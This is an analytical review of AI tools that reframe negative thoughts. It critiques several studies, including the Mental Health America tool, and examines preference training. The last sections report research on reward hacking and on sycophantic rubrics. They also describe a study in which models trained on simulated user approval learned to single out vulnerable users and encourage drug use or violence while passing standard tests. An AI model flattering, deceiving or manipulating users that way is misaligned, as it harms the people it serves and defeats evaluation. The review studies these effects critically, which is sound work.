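Empathy made the biggest difference when people chose between versions of a reframe, but Sharma and colleagues don't list it among the attributes linked to higher ratings. People may prefer a sympathetic reframe to a colder one when they see both, but not rate it as more helpful when they see it alone.

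### The five-step tool

For the second study, published in 2024, the team turned the experiment into a full self-help tool and opened it to anyone aged 13 or over. Using the PhD student from the first section as an example, Sharma and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The student writes down the thought, "I'll never complete my PhD".
2. They describe the situation, which is that a research project failed.
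3. They name the emotion and rate its strength, here stress at 9 out of 10.
4. A fine-tuned GPT-3 ranks 13 thinking traps by how likely they are. For this thought it gives catastrophizing 70%, fortune telling 23% and overgeneralizing 7%. The student reads the definitions and selects the traps that fit.
5. GPT-3 suggests three reframes. The student picks one or writes their own, then edits it. They can ask for more suggestions that fit their situation better, add next steps or offer more support.

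In a test of the fourth step, the model's first guess at the thinking trap was right 63% of the time, so the user's own choice matters. The fifth step can reintroduce a trap. One sample reframe for the student ends with "I'm sure I will do better next time", which is still fortune telling, though more hopeful than the original thought.

The tool filters out suggestions that contain hate, sexual content, violence or references to self-harm, but not suggestions that make claims unsupported by what the user wrote.

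### The questions behind the headline figures

Participants rated the strength of their emotion before and after using the tool. They then said how far they agreed with four statements.

| Outcome | Question or statement | Positive answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | "How strong is your emotion?" (1 to 10, asked twice) | 67.64% reported a drop | Down 1.90 points |
| Relatability | "I believe in the reframe I came with" | 80.49% | 3.84 out of 5 |
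| Helpfulness | "The reframe helped me deal with the thoughts I was struggling with" | 65.65% | 3.33 |
| Memorability | "I will remember this reframe the next time I experience this thought" | 70.49% | 3.52 |
| Learning | "I learned how I can deal with future negative thoughts" | 67.38% | 3.39 |

All of these measure how a person feels or what they believe within minutes of finishing. The statement about memory required participants to make a prediction, and the researchers didn't contact anyone later to see whether it came true. In the 2023 paper, the researchers described memorability as a partial substitute for longer-term evidence.

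About a quarter of people (24.56%) reported no change in their emotion, and 7.80% felt worse, mostly by a single point. The headline figures have no comparison group, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the tool. People look for help when they feel especially bad, and strong feelings often ease within minutes anyway. Writing about the problem may also help, regardless of the model's suggestions.

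People who initially rated their emotion above 7 improved by 2.13 points, while everyone else improved by 0.95. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the most distressed people may benefit most. But people who start with higher ratings also have more room to improve, and extreme feelings tend to move back towards normal. The more distressed group also believed their reframes less (3.65 against 3.98) and found them less helpful (3.09 against 3.49), which is the opposite of what one would expect if the reframes had caused their larger improvement.

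### Who answered

The paper's total of 15,531 participants covers several experiments that ran in parallel. The percentages in the table above come from 1,922 of them.

Of the 43,347 people who consented, 27,816 (64%) left before completing the outcome survey, and the analysis excludes them. This dropout rate is lower than the 70% to 99.5% that the paper cites as typical for online self-help tools. But people who found the suggestions useless had less reason to stay. If the tool helped 65.65% of everyone who finished and nobody who left, it helped about 24% of those who consented. The true figure is probably higher, because some people leave for other reasons, such as a phone call.

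The published averages are also not entirely consistent. The belief ratings imply that about 42% of people started with an emotion above 7, but the figures for the drop in emotion imply about 80%. The survey questions were optional, so different people may have answered different ones.

### Removing one feature at a time

The most informative part of the second study is a set of randomized trials. In each trial, a randomly chosen half of the participants used a version of the tool without one feature.

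| Feature | People | Result with the feature, compared with without |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about the situation | 1,636 | Helpfulness 3.31 against 3.22; no significant difference in belief |
| Asking about the emotion | 4,016 | Belief 3.72 against 3.87 |
| Explaining thinking traps | 1,850 | No significant difference |
| Offering further suggestions | 2,165 | Emotion down 2.19 against 1.77; no significant difference in the other ratings |

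When the model had only the thought to work from, without the person's account of the situation, people found its reframes almost as helpful and believed them about as much. This may be partly because the thought itself often contains a few facts. Still, ratings that barely change when the model has much less information can't be very sensitive to how well a reframe fits the facts.

Even the small gain in helpfulness is uncertain. The paper gives two different p-values for it, 0.0192 and 0.0104, and both look too small. If these ratings varied as much as the helpfulness ratings in the main results, a gap of at least 0.09 between groups of about 800 would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

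Asking people about their emotions made them believe their reframes slightly less. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who had just described their feelings expected the model's reframes to address those feelings, but the model didn't use this information.

Being able to ask for more suggestions reduced negative emotion without making people believe their reframes more. Only 38.6% of those who had the option used it. In this trial arm, people who asked to feel "more supported and validated" reported a larger drop in negative emotion than those who didn't, again with no significant difference in how much they believed the reframe or how well they expected to remember it. They chose this request themselves, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the trial. But both results suggest that a tool can make people feel better without giving them a thought they find more convincing.

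### Adolescents and different kinds of problem

Participants aged 17 or under rated helpfulness at 2.87, below the average of 3.19 in this part of the study. The team noticed that adolescents wrote the simplest thoughts and reframes, and suspected the suggestions were too complicated for them. In a further randomized trial, GPT-3 rewrote suggestions in a more casual style that a fifth grader (aged about 10) could understand.

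| Age | People | Helpfulness, simpler wording | Helpfulness, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | 148 | 3.17 | 2.77 |
| 15–17 | 174 | 3.19 | 2.76 |

Simpler wording raised helpfulness by about 0.4 points for these adolescents but made no significant difference for adults. The samples are small, but the gain was almost the same in both adolescent age groups, which makes it more credible. It was more than four times the gain from asking participants about their situation, though this comparison is rough because the two trials involved different people. Simpler wording also makes a false reframe easier to read.

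Satisfaction also varied with the kind of problem. People with problems at work rated helpfulness at 3.54, compared with 2.74 for those with thoughts about loneliness and 2.66 for hopelessness. A fine-tuned GPT-3 sorted the problems into 16 categories and was right 73% of the time in a test, so some people are probably in the wrong group.

Some participants called the suggestions for complex problems "superficial" or "artificial". It may also be easier to find another explanation for one bad day at work than for months of being alone. Someone who thinks they have nobody may be right, and reframing the thought won't give them company. A comforting explanation of a manager's decision is easy to accept and often hard to check, so the higher ratings for work problems don't mean those reframes were more accurate.

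### What people flagged

Each suggestion had a button for flagging it as inappropriate. In the second study, people flagged 301 of 46,593 suggestions, or 0.65%. The 46,593 suggestions equal exactly three for each of the 15,531 people who finished the survey, so the count doesn't seem to include suggestions shown to people who left early.

The researchers reviewed the flagged suggestions and found a few dozen that repeated the person's harsh words. For one person's thought "I'm a failure", the suggested reframe began "I may be a 'failure'". None of the flagged suggestions referred to suicide or self-harm. In the first study, 19 of the 32 flagged reframes were too generic, and another eight may have been hard for the person to relate to.

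As in the first study, the flagging rate doesn't count wrong assumptions that users didn't notice or were glad to believe. The 0.65% rate suggests that openly offensive or dangerous text was rare, since users would probably notice it, but it doesn't show that false reassurance was rare. Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026) nevertheless say in *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* that the rate confirms that the safety filters work. Tim Althoff, a member of their team, also worked on both studies.

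### Later trials

The tool is still on Mental Health America's website, and Arnaout and colleagues report that it has served more than 160,000 people. As evidence that it works, they cite the results described above. Neither study compared a reframe with what had happened, and neither measured whether anyone's depression or anxiety improved. Arnaout and colleagues propose that an intervention should also improve areas of life such as relationships or work, and that its benefits should last. They also want developers to test for "inappropriate reassurance", which neither study did.

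More recent studies have used newer models, mostly with smaller groups. In *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, Held, Pridgen and colleagues (2025) gave 61 adults access to a tool based on GPT-4o that questions a belief in conversation. The study lasted four weeks, longer than either study above, and participants used the tool about seven times on average. At the end, they reported small reductions in symptoms of depression (an effect size of 0.30), social anxiety (0.25), post-traumatic stress (0.28) and obsessive-compulsive disorder (0.33). The study had no control group, and many participants had mild symptoms to begin with, so it can't show that the tool caused the change.

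Socrates 2.0 also has a hidden second model that rates how far the user's belief has shifted, as a possible sign of progress. This makes sense if the belief is false, but if someone rightly believes that their partner is having an affair, losing that belief would also count as progress.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a chatbot that asks questions and leaves the user to find the reframe. Among 100 employees of a technology company, stress about the situation fell by a modest 0.29 points on a five-point scale after one session, but this study also had no control group. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 90 Chinese-speaking volunteers to one of three models, measured their mood before and after a conversation, and reported an advantage for their own model. All three groups talked to a model, so the trial didn't measure how much people would have improved without one.

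Controlled trials of such short exercises are feasible. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) randomly assigned 237 students to an AI-generated exercise or a control condition, although the exercise wasn't specifically about reframing.

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) distinguished feeling better from examining the evidence in a randomized experiment with 389 adults, most of them students (*Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*). Each participant imagined one of four everyday situations, such as waiting too long for a reply to a message. They then read one of four kinds of feedback, drafted by an AI and edited by the researchers, and wrote a balanced thought of their own. The researchers scored these thoughts on whether they separated facts from inferences, offered another explanation and reached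 a balanced conclusion.

Empathetic feedback improved people's mood more than Socratic questioning did, but questioning led them to write better-reasoned thoughts. Feedback that began with empathy and then turned to the evidence weakened belief in the negative thought the most. The participants were imagining someone else's problem, so the effects may differ for people in distress. A developer who judged feedback only by how much it improved mood would choose empathy over questioning, and users would get less practice at testing their thoughts.

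## Whether people believe and own a reframe written for them

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants read feedback and then wrote a balanced thought of their own. Most reframing tools write the thought for the user, often in the first person, so the user may read "I can handle this" without having thought it. They may find the sentence sensible but not believe it, or believe it but not feel that it is theirs. Researchers call the feeling that something is "mine" psychological ownership. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) explains that AI writing tools put this feeling at risk because people may feel less attached to a text, and less responsible for it, if a model helped write it.

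### A journal entry rewritten in the first person

Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, studied what happens when a model rewrites a person's whole account of a problem. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 28 people, 27 of them graduate students, from universities in the northeastern United States. None reported a current mental health diagnosis. Each participant spent 10 to 15 minutes writing a journal-style entry about a recent stressful experience, then read GPT-4o's rewrite of it. The rewrite kept the first person, so the model's perspective appeared as the participant's own.

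GPT-4o produced this text through a series of prompts. It listed the writer's thoughts and feelings, looked for distortions, questioned the thoughts, wrote more balanced ones and suggested actions that fit the writer's values. One prompt was to ask questions "to verify the accuracy of the thoughts", but participants never saw these questions and so couldn't answer them. The last prompt was for a text that was more positive and motivating but kept the essence of the original.

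Participants answered the same survey after writing their entry and after reading the rewrite.

| Measure | Scale | Average change | Share who changed in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative affect (feelings such as nervous or ashamed) | 1–5 | −0.61 | 61% |
| Emotional intensity | 1–10 | −1.39 | 75% |
| Positive affect (feelings such as inspired or determined) | 1–5 | +0.05 | 32% |
| "I believe this text represents my current self" | 1–5 | −1.29 | 68% |
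| "I believe this text represents my aspired self" | 1–5 | +0.61 | 54% |
| "I identify this text as my own writing" | 1–5 | −1.93 | 79% |

On average, people felt less bad after reading a text they thought represented them less well. But the study had no control group. The first survey came right after participants explored their "deepest feelings" about something stressful, so their negative emotions would probably have eased somewhat even without the rewrite. Yang and colleagues report averages and percentages for these changes but no significance tests.

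Ownership fell the most, which is unsurprising because the statement is about "my own writing" and participants knew that an AI had rewritten the text. Someone who fully adopted the new perspective could still truthfully disagree with the statement, so it probably measures authorship more than the feeling that a thought is "mine". The drop in how well the text fit participants' current selves is more informative, because a text written by someone else can still represent a person well.

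### Whose voice it is

In interviews, some participants said the rewrite mirrored their own thoughts. Others saw another version of themselves in it, which could feel inspiring or intrusive. A third group treated it as advice from an outsider, and one of them compared the AI to a stranger whose praise meant little.

Some people found suggestions written in the first person easier to accept because they felt "really coming from me". Others disliked the first person for the same reason. One asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" Another was open to suggestions from a different voice "as long as it doesn't pretend to be me". Yang and colleagues therefore propose that a tool address the user as "you" when it offers a view far from the user's own.

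People who saw themselves mirrored in the rewrite found it comforting. One said it showed his thoughts were "not stupid, they are solid". But GPT-4o had only his account of the situation, so its agreement was not evidence that he had judged it correctly. Yang and colleagues distinguish a welcome resemblance to the user from sycophancy, which they describe as colluding with the user's negative thoughts. This definition is too narrow for reframing, because a model can also be sycophantic by agreeing with what a person would like to be true.

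### What participants corrected

After the second survey, participants could highlight, strike out or edit parts of the rewrite while thinking aloud. Their edits are the study's best evidence about accuracy, because they could compare the text with their own memory of the events.

One participant edited a passage about spending five hours with someone and explained that the model had misinterpreted some of what they wrote. Another changed a sentence in which they "commit" to embracing their identity and values, because they weren't confident enough to say it aloud. A sentence like "I commit to this" is false if the person doesn't intend to do it. Others also toned down assertive or overly positive language.

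Some errors were omissions. One participant had described the worry she carried "right up to the very last moment", and she complained that the rewrite reduced her story to a happy ending. Such a summary could misrepresent what the experience was like even if every sentence in it were true.

Another participant's visa status prevented him from visiting his family. The rewrite included "I can find ways to stay connected and supported", which he dismissed as "empty talk". Yang and colleagues conclude that the AI needed more context. However, he had written about the visa, so missing context is at most part of the explanation. The sentence may be true, since he could presumably phone his family, but his objection was that it didn't address his being unable to visit them.

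Many complaints had little to do with accuracy. One participant accepted the content of the rewrite as "understandable and valid" but found the tone unnatural, and another found the advice too familiar. Yang and colleagues give four examples of edits but no count of factual errors, so we can't tell how often the model got something wrong. The participants had also agreed to discuss the text with researchers, so they probably read it more critically than someone using an app alone would.

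### Feeling authentic and being accurate

The authenticity ratings measure how well a text matches the way people see themselves, whereas accuracy is about whether it fits the facts. Negative thoughts often feel authentic, which is partly why they are hard to give up. Yang and colleagues cite self-verification theory, the idea that people want others to see them as they see themselves. Someone who thinks they are incompetent may feel that "I'm bad at my job" represents them better than Reframe A, even though A claims much less.

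A reframe can therefore score badly on fit with the current self for at least three reasons: it may contain a false claim, be in the wrong style, or express a sound view that the person doesn't hold yet. In the last case, a therapist would expect a low score at the start.

Fit with the aspired self is even weaker evidence that a reframe is true, because people aspire to things that aren't true of them yet. One participant noticed that the AI sometimes exaggerated the benefits of his situation, but he could still see himself growing into the person it described. That description may help him as a goal. Similarly, the user whose manager moved them off a project might aspire to be the valued employee Reframe B implies they already are, but that aspiration isn't evidence of why the manager moved them.

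People are well placed to notice errors about their own feelings, intentions and actions, but less so about other people's motives. The user in the manager example could reject B because they remember the missed deadlines and the warning. If they would rather not think about the deadlines or the warning, B may feel authentic, especially since it starts with a hurt they do feel.

Yang and colleagues recommend that tools learn a user's writing style so that reframes feel more authentic. This would probably improve the ratings, but it wouldn't make any claim in the text more accurate. It might also remove odd phrases that can make a reader stop and check. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), which examines how models rewrite personal narratives, argues that the model may already have reshaped details that still seem to carry the writer's voice.

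### A chatbot that only asks questions

Another option is to have users write their own reframes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instructed their GPT-4o chatbot to acknowledge answers and ask for clarification, but not to supply advice or reframes. After the ten questions described earlier, it asked how the new perspective might influence future reactions. The employees who tested it wrote an average of 284 words each and spent about 23 minutes on the exercise.

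They answered four sets of questions before and after. Afterward, they reported slightly less stress about the situation and saw stress as somewhat more useful, with their average score on an eight-item measure of stress mindset rising from 20.71 to 22.41. They also found the situation slightly less demanding and felt slightly more able to cope with it, but neither change was statistically significant.

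Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used three automatic measures of the users' messages and found that stress and negative sentiment decreased during the conversation. They treat this as supporting evidence, but the questions move from troubles to opportunities, which could produce the same pattern. Users who go along with the later questions will sound more positive even if they feel no different.

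The researchers didn't measure belief or ownership, so their results can't show whether people accept their own reframes more readily than participants in Yang's study accepted GPT-4o's. But in the conversation logs, people reached conclusions that a model could only have guessed at. One employee, who at first felt unsupported by colleagues, later wrote "maybe I need to consider I am burnt out on the role". This identifies a possible cause that the person can look into, even though it isn't a cheerful thought.

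Some employees found the exercise too long, repetitive or scripted, and some disliked what they saw as imitation empathy. Two other complaints are more relevant to accuracy. One employee objected that the chatbot assumed everyone involved was reasonable and collaborative, although the other team had already shown otherwise. A question, like a reframe, can contain a false assumption. Another employee reported "lots of validation" and would have liked the chatbot to challenge them.

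A third employee welcomed the validation as a sign "that there isn't something I'm missing", although the chatbot had no way to verify this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge the risk of too much validation and say they did not systematically evaluate the quality of the chatbot's replies.

### Marking progress as people talk

Xu and colleagues also had users write their own reframes. They turned the steps of the Mental Health America tool into a conversation and prompted the model to help users "write a more balanced thought themselves", to ask whether there could be another explanation, and not to force positivity. The prompt describes a reframe as a more complete thought that "still respects the difficult parts of the situation", which is close to the purpose of a thought record.

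Thirty US adults had a conversation of this kind about a personal concern. Half, chosen at random, also saw Thought-GPS, a panel of cards that lit up when the model detected progress in what they wrote. The five kinds of progress included recognizing a biased thought, checking the facts and finding a balanced view. Each card quoted the user's words and explained why they might indicate progress.

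The group with the progress cards reported being clearer about how they might change, and their anxiety fell more. The effects on mood and stress were too uncertain to show whether the cards helped. All of these estimates are imprecise because each group had only 15 people. The researchers report clear differences on only six of the 19 survey items about goals and reflection. Both groups wrote their own balanced thoughts, so the experiment did not test whether a self-written reframe works better than one from a model.

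Each card in the study also had "Agree", "Not sure" and "Disagree" buttons that let participants correct the model, but only two participants used them. In the interviews, people mostly said that the markers were right, and they may have been, although Xu and colleagues didn't fully validate them. But one participant described each new card as "a little dopamine rush", and people have little reason to question something that feels like a reward.

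One participant objected because the system had treated a real financial threat mainly as a thinking pattern, when the person had run out of money and was borrowing from friends. Judith Beck gave "I'm going to run out of money" as an example of a negative thought that may be entirely true. Asking users to write their own reframe doesn't prevent this mistake if the conversation starts from the assumption that the thought is what needs to change.

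### Who writes the reframe and who notices a mistake

None of these three studies measured how many people notice a false detail deliberately put into a reframe, so the last column of the table is inference.

| Arrangement | What researchers measured | Likely effect on noticing a false detail |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes | Yang and colleagues: lower negative emotion, ownership and fit with the current self | The user has to find the error in fluent text written as if by them |
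| The user edits | Yang and colleagues: examples of corrections, but no ratings of the edited text | Better, if the user knows the facts and takes the trouble to check |
| The user writes, guided by questions | Bhattacharjee and colleagues: a small drop in stress. Xu and colleagues: the effect of progress cards | The model adds fewer details, but nobody may check the user's own claims |

The first arrangement is worrying because a model may change the meaning of a statement even when told to preserve it, and the person may not notice. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants answered questions about an event they had witnessed, and the researchers secretly altered some of the answers. Most participants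 then justified something they had not said and that had never happened. Most of those who missed the changes were also less consistent about the altered details in a later memory test.

Users of a reframing tool know that a model has rewritten their text, so they are probably more alert than these participants were. But they may also want the new version to be true. The low sense of ownership in Yang's study could be useful if people examine a text more carefully when they don't regard it as theirs. None of these studies tested this.

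Editing a reframe should make people read it more closely, and it may also restore some ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which people felt more ownership when the AI edited their text than when it wrote the text, and when they added its suggestions by hand than when the tool inserted them automatically. People also felt more ownership of AI-written stories after typing longer prompts. A tool could therefore make a reframe feel more like the user's own by asking them to type more, even if they never check its claims.

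The third arrangement gives the model less opportunity to invent details, and the user may mention the missed deadlines when answering its questions. But if the model asks what else might explain the manager's decision, the user could also answer that it was a staffing decision. Reframe B would then be in the user's own words and feel entirely theirs, even though it is false.

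## What happens when models are trained on ratings or user approval

Most of the ratings described so far measured reframes that a model had already written. Developers can also train the model on ratings, so that it writes more of what scored well. Ratings that fail to detect some false explanations are more harmful in training than in evaluation, because the model learns to write more false explanations if they tend to score well.

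Zhou and colleagues, who rejected BLEU and ROUGE in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, trained two reframing models on scores from an evaluator model. None of the reframing studies discussed so far trained a model on live users' approval. Sharma and colleagues collected visitors' choices and ratings, but only to compare versions. The evidence about training on approval therefore comes from studies of advice and conversation.

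### How a rating becomes a training target

Preference training usually starts with pairs of texts, one preferred to the other. When a visitor to the Mental Health America website picked one of three versions of a reframe, the choice produced two pairs, each made up of the chosen version and one of the others. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single text. A developer can use an evaluator model's scores directly as rewards, or use them to pair a high-scoring text with a low-scoring one.

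Training on ratings makes a model more likely to produce texts like the better-rated ones. One user may choose a reframe because it is true and another because it is flattering, but the training data don't record these reasons.

### Attributional style

The approach of Zhou and colleagues comes from the theory of learned helplessness, which links depression to the way people explain bad events. The theory describes causes on three dimensions:

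- An internal cause lies in the person and an external one in their circumstances. Someone who didn't get a raise might blame their lack of talent or the company's budget.
- A stable cause lasts, while an unstable one passes.
- A global cause affects all of life, while a specific one affects a single situation.

A person's attributional style is the kind of cause they habitually give for events. According to the theory, people who attribute bad events to internal, stable and global causes are more prone to depression. Attributional reframing shifts the explanation towards external, temporary and specific causes.

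This makes sense for someone who blames themselves for everything, since they must sometimes be wrong. It is a less reliable guide to any single event, because poor work is sometimes the reason a person doesn't get a raise.

Zhou and colleagues built a dataset of 42,000 events with explanations to train and test models, using events from existing collections, including the one by Ziems and colleagues. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, wrote the explanations in the requested styles. A second model removed inconsistent, catastrophizing or harmful texts, and experts reviewed the style labels for which the models' confidence was low. These steps could not establish the real cause of an event.

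In one published example of an external explanation, someone has missed out on celebrating their birthday with others. Llama attributes this to work and bad timing, then adds "it's not about me not being on their minds", a made-up claim that relies on mind reading.

The dataset also sorts events into seven categories. One of them, "Incompetent", covers people who couldn't complete a task because they lacked the skills or knowledge. The cause in this definition is internal, so a reframe that attributes the event only to external causes would contradict it.

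### The four-part rubric

An evaluator model scores each reframe from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Attributional shift has a separate scale for each dimension.

| Criterion | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Attributional shift, internal to external | "I failed because I'm just not smart enough." | "The project failed because the client kept changing requirements and the team was understaffed." |
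| Attributional shift, stable to unstable | The person says they always ruin things and that this is who they are | The person didn't prepare properly for one interview and will change this for the next |
| Attributional shift, global to specific | The person ruins everything, whatever the situation | The person missed one deadline by overestimating what they could do in a day |
| Catastrophizing | More dramatic than the original | Calm and balanced |
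| Coherence | Disjointed | Moves clearly from the problem to a response |
| Coping | No attempt to deal with the problem | Specific steps that fit the problem |

A high score for catastrophizing means that the reframe contains little of it.

On two of the three attribution scales, a reframe can score 5 and still leave responsibility with the person. In the best examples, the person either didn't prepare or overestimated what they could do.

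On the internal-to-external scale, a reframe scores 5 when blame is "placed entirely outside the self", while "I underestimated the time, and the scope changed last minute" scores only 3. If the person did underestimate the time, the reframe that scores 3 is more accurate.

The rubric has no criterion for whether the new cause is true. The attribution scales measure only where the text places the cause, so an evaluator can apply them without knowing what happened. A reframe that gives a false external cause can score full marks if its coping plan is good and its tone is calm.

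### Choosing the best and worst reframes

The overall score s is the average of the four:

s = (attributional shift + catastrophizing + coherence + coping) / 4

Zhou and colleagues used these scores to make training pairs:

1. A model writes several reframes for the same prompt, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The evaluator scores each one.
3. The reframe with the highest overall score becomes the preferred text, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected text.
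4. The team drops the pair if the scores differ by less than 0.5 or if the wording is nearly identical.

Suppose two reframes score the same on everything except attributional shift. One splits the blame between the person and their circumstances and scores 3, while the other blames only the circumstances and scores 5. Their overall scores differ by (5 − 3) / 4 = 0.5, which is just enough to make a training pair. The model can learn to avoid the shared explanation even if nothing else is wrong with it.

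Picking the top-scoring candidate can also make a fault much more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reframe in five contains an unfounded but flattering cause, and that these reframes always score slightly higher than the rest. If the model writes five candidates, the chance that at least one has this fault is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The fault would then appear in about 67% of the examples the model is trained to prefer, up from 20% of the reframes it writes.

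### The DPO loss, term by term

The team trained the models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without building a separate model to predict ratings. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

L(θ) = −log σ( β × [ log( πθ(y⁺|x) / πθ(y⁻|x) ) − log( π₀(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred reframe and y⁻ is the rejected one. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

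- πθ(y⁺|x) is the probability that the model now in training writes the preferred reframe, where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. πθ(y⁻|x) is the same for the rejected reframe.
- The first logarithm compares these two probabilities. It rises as the model comes to favour the preferred reframe.
- π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The second logarithm makes the same comparison for this copy, so subtracting it leaves only the change since training began.
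- β controls how strongly the loss responds to that change.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It turns 0 into 0.5.
- The minus sign and the outer logarithm make the loss small when σ's output is near 1 and large when it is near 0.

At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training increases the ratio of the preferred reframe's probability to the rejected one's tenfold, the bracket becomes log 10, or about 2.3. If β is 0.5, σ then gives 0.76 and the loss falls to 0.27.

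The four scores only determine which reframe is y⁺ and which is y⁻, and don't appear in the formula. A reframe therefore affects the model in the same way whether it won because it had a better plan or because it shifted the blame.

### What the training changed

Zhou and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). The table shows scores before and after training, averaged over the two models.

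| Direction of the reframe | Attributional shift | Catastrophizing | Coping | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global to specific | 4.30 → 4.90 | 3.81 → 4.16 | 3.82 → 4.72 | 4.96 → 4.99 |
| Internal to external | 4.39 → 4.89 | 4.10 → 4.34 | 3.76 → 4.02 | 4.96 → 4.99 |
| Stable to unstable | 3.96 → 4.55 | 3.90 → 4.38 | 3.00 → 4.14 | 4.71 → 4.92 |

Attributional shift rose by 0.565 on average. Coping had the largest single gain, 1.113 points, when the models reframed stable causes as temporary. Coherence had little room to improve.

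Internal-to-external reframes scored 4.89 on average. Scores are whole numbers up to 5, so at least 88% of these reframes must have scored 5. If the evaluator rated them on the internal-to-external scale, as the rubric implies, the trained models put the cause entirely outside the person in nearly nine cases out of ten. It is unlikely that the person had no part in the event that often.

Coping improved least in this direction, by 0.26 points. One possible reason is that people have less to work on when the cause is entirely outside them. It is easier to find a next step after "I didn't prepare" than after "the client kept changing requirements".

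Training DeepSeek-R1 on the preferred reframes alone raised the first three scores by only 0.08 to 0.15 points and lowered coherence by 0.19. DPO, which also uses the rejected reframes, raised the same three scores by 0.32 to 0.70 points and slightly raised coherence. Most of the gain therefore depended on contrast with the rejected reframes, which is a problem if some of them scored low for admitting a mistake.

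### Three checks for reward hacking

A model engages in reward hacking when it raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues worried that their models had merely learned the evaluator's taste in style, so they ran three checks that didn't use the rubric:

- They counted absolutist words, which research associates with unhealthy thinking. These words became 50.6% less frequent after training.
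- A separate program for classifying emotions found much less fear in the reframes, while joy stayed about the same.
- Two judges compared 100 pairs of reframes from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the trained model's version in 79 pairs, and a human expert did so in 84.

These results make it unlikely that the gains only reflected one evaluator's quirks. Three people had also scored 1,000 reframes with the same rubric, and their rankings closely matched the evaluator's (average correlation 0.95).

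However, none of the checks tests whether the new cause is true. For example, "The client kept changing requirements" contains no absolutist words, whether or not it is true. A comforting explanation can reduce fear even if it is false. The two blind judges could not find out the real cause, because a language model had written the original explanations. Neither could the people who scored the 1,000 reframes, who were also instructed to give the highest score to a fully external cause.

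The models may well have become better at exactly what the rubric measures. If so, the problem is that a reframe can score well without being accurate, which isn't reward hacking in the narrow sense that these checks address. For example, someone who missed a deadline through carelessness can get a calm, coherent reframe that blames the schedule and includes a useful plan, and every measure will show an improvement.

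Zhou and colleagues warn against "mechanically forcing attributional shifts that invalidate users' lived experiences". They call this a form of toxic positivity, especially harmful to people facing real adversity. Someone being evicted, for instance, doesn't need to hear that the trouble is temporary. Their warning is about dismissing real external problems, but moving a thought along the internal-to-external scale can also dismiss a person's real mistakes. The team restricts deployment to experiments in which a clinician interprets the reframes, and a clinician who knows the client could catch either error.

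### Rubrics that reward support

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested similar rubrics for general conversation and did measure whether agreement was justified. Their team at Meta is separate from the one behind the ten-question chatbot. They studied "inappropriate agreement", their term for validating a claim that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. It is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

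The researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. For comparison, each value also had a rubric that favoured its opposite.

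The team trained a small model, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), separately on each rubric. For every prompt, the model wrote several responses and a judge gave each a reward rᵢ. Training favoured responses that beat the average of their group:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for the models trained on the opposite rubrics, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. The overall gap grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500.

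The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values because they expected a problem. Twenty randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions. The experiment shows that a rubric for a good quality can increase unjustified agreement as a side effect, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real products. Unlike Zhou's evaluation, the test labeled which claims deserved agreement, so the researchers could detect the effect.

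### Simulated users with a thumbs-up button

When a model is trained on user approval, the person seeking help rates its replies instead of an automated judge. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of training on simulated users, because harming real ones would have been unethical. The researchers started with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), which already had safety training. In each round, the model replied to the simulated users, another language model generated their thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

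In the therapy-talk setting, a simulated user tells a chatbot therapist about a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or becoming violent. At first, the researchers had every user approve of encouragement. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging these wishes and sometimes advising users on how to act on them.

Williams and colleagues accepted that many people in therapy-like conversations might prefer a difficult truth, so they reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful replies. Even when only 2% did so, the model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers had described the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect remained when they used other cues.

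A model that misleads one user in fifty can still have excellent ratings, so a good average doesn't show that a tool is safe. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity may also miss the problem, since the models that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback often scored no worse on them than before.

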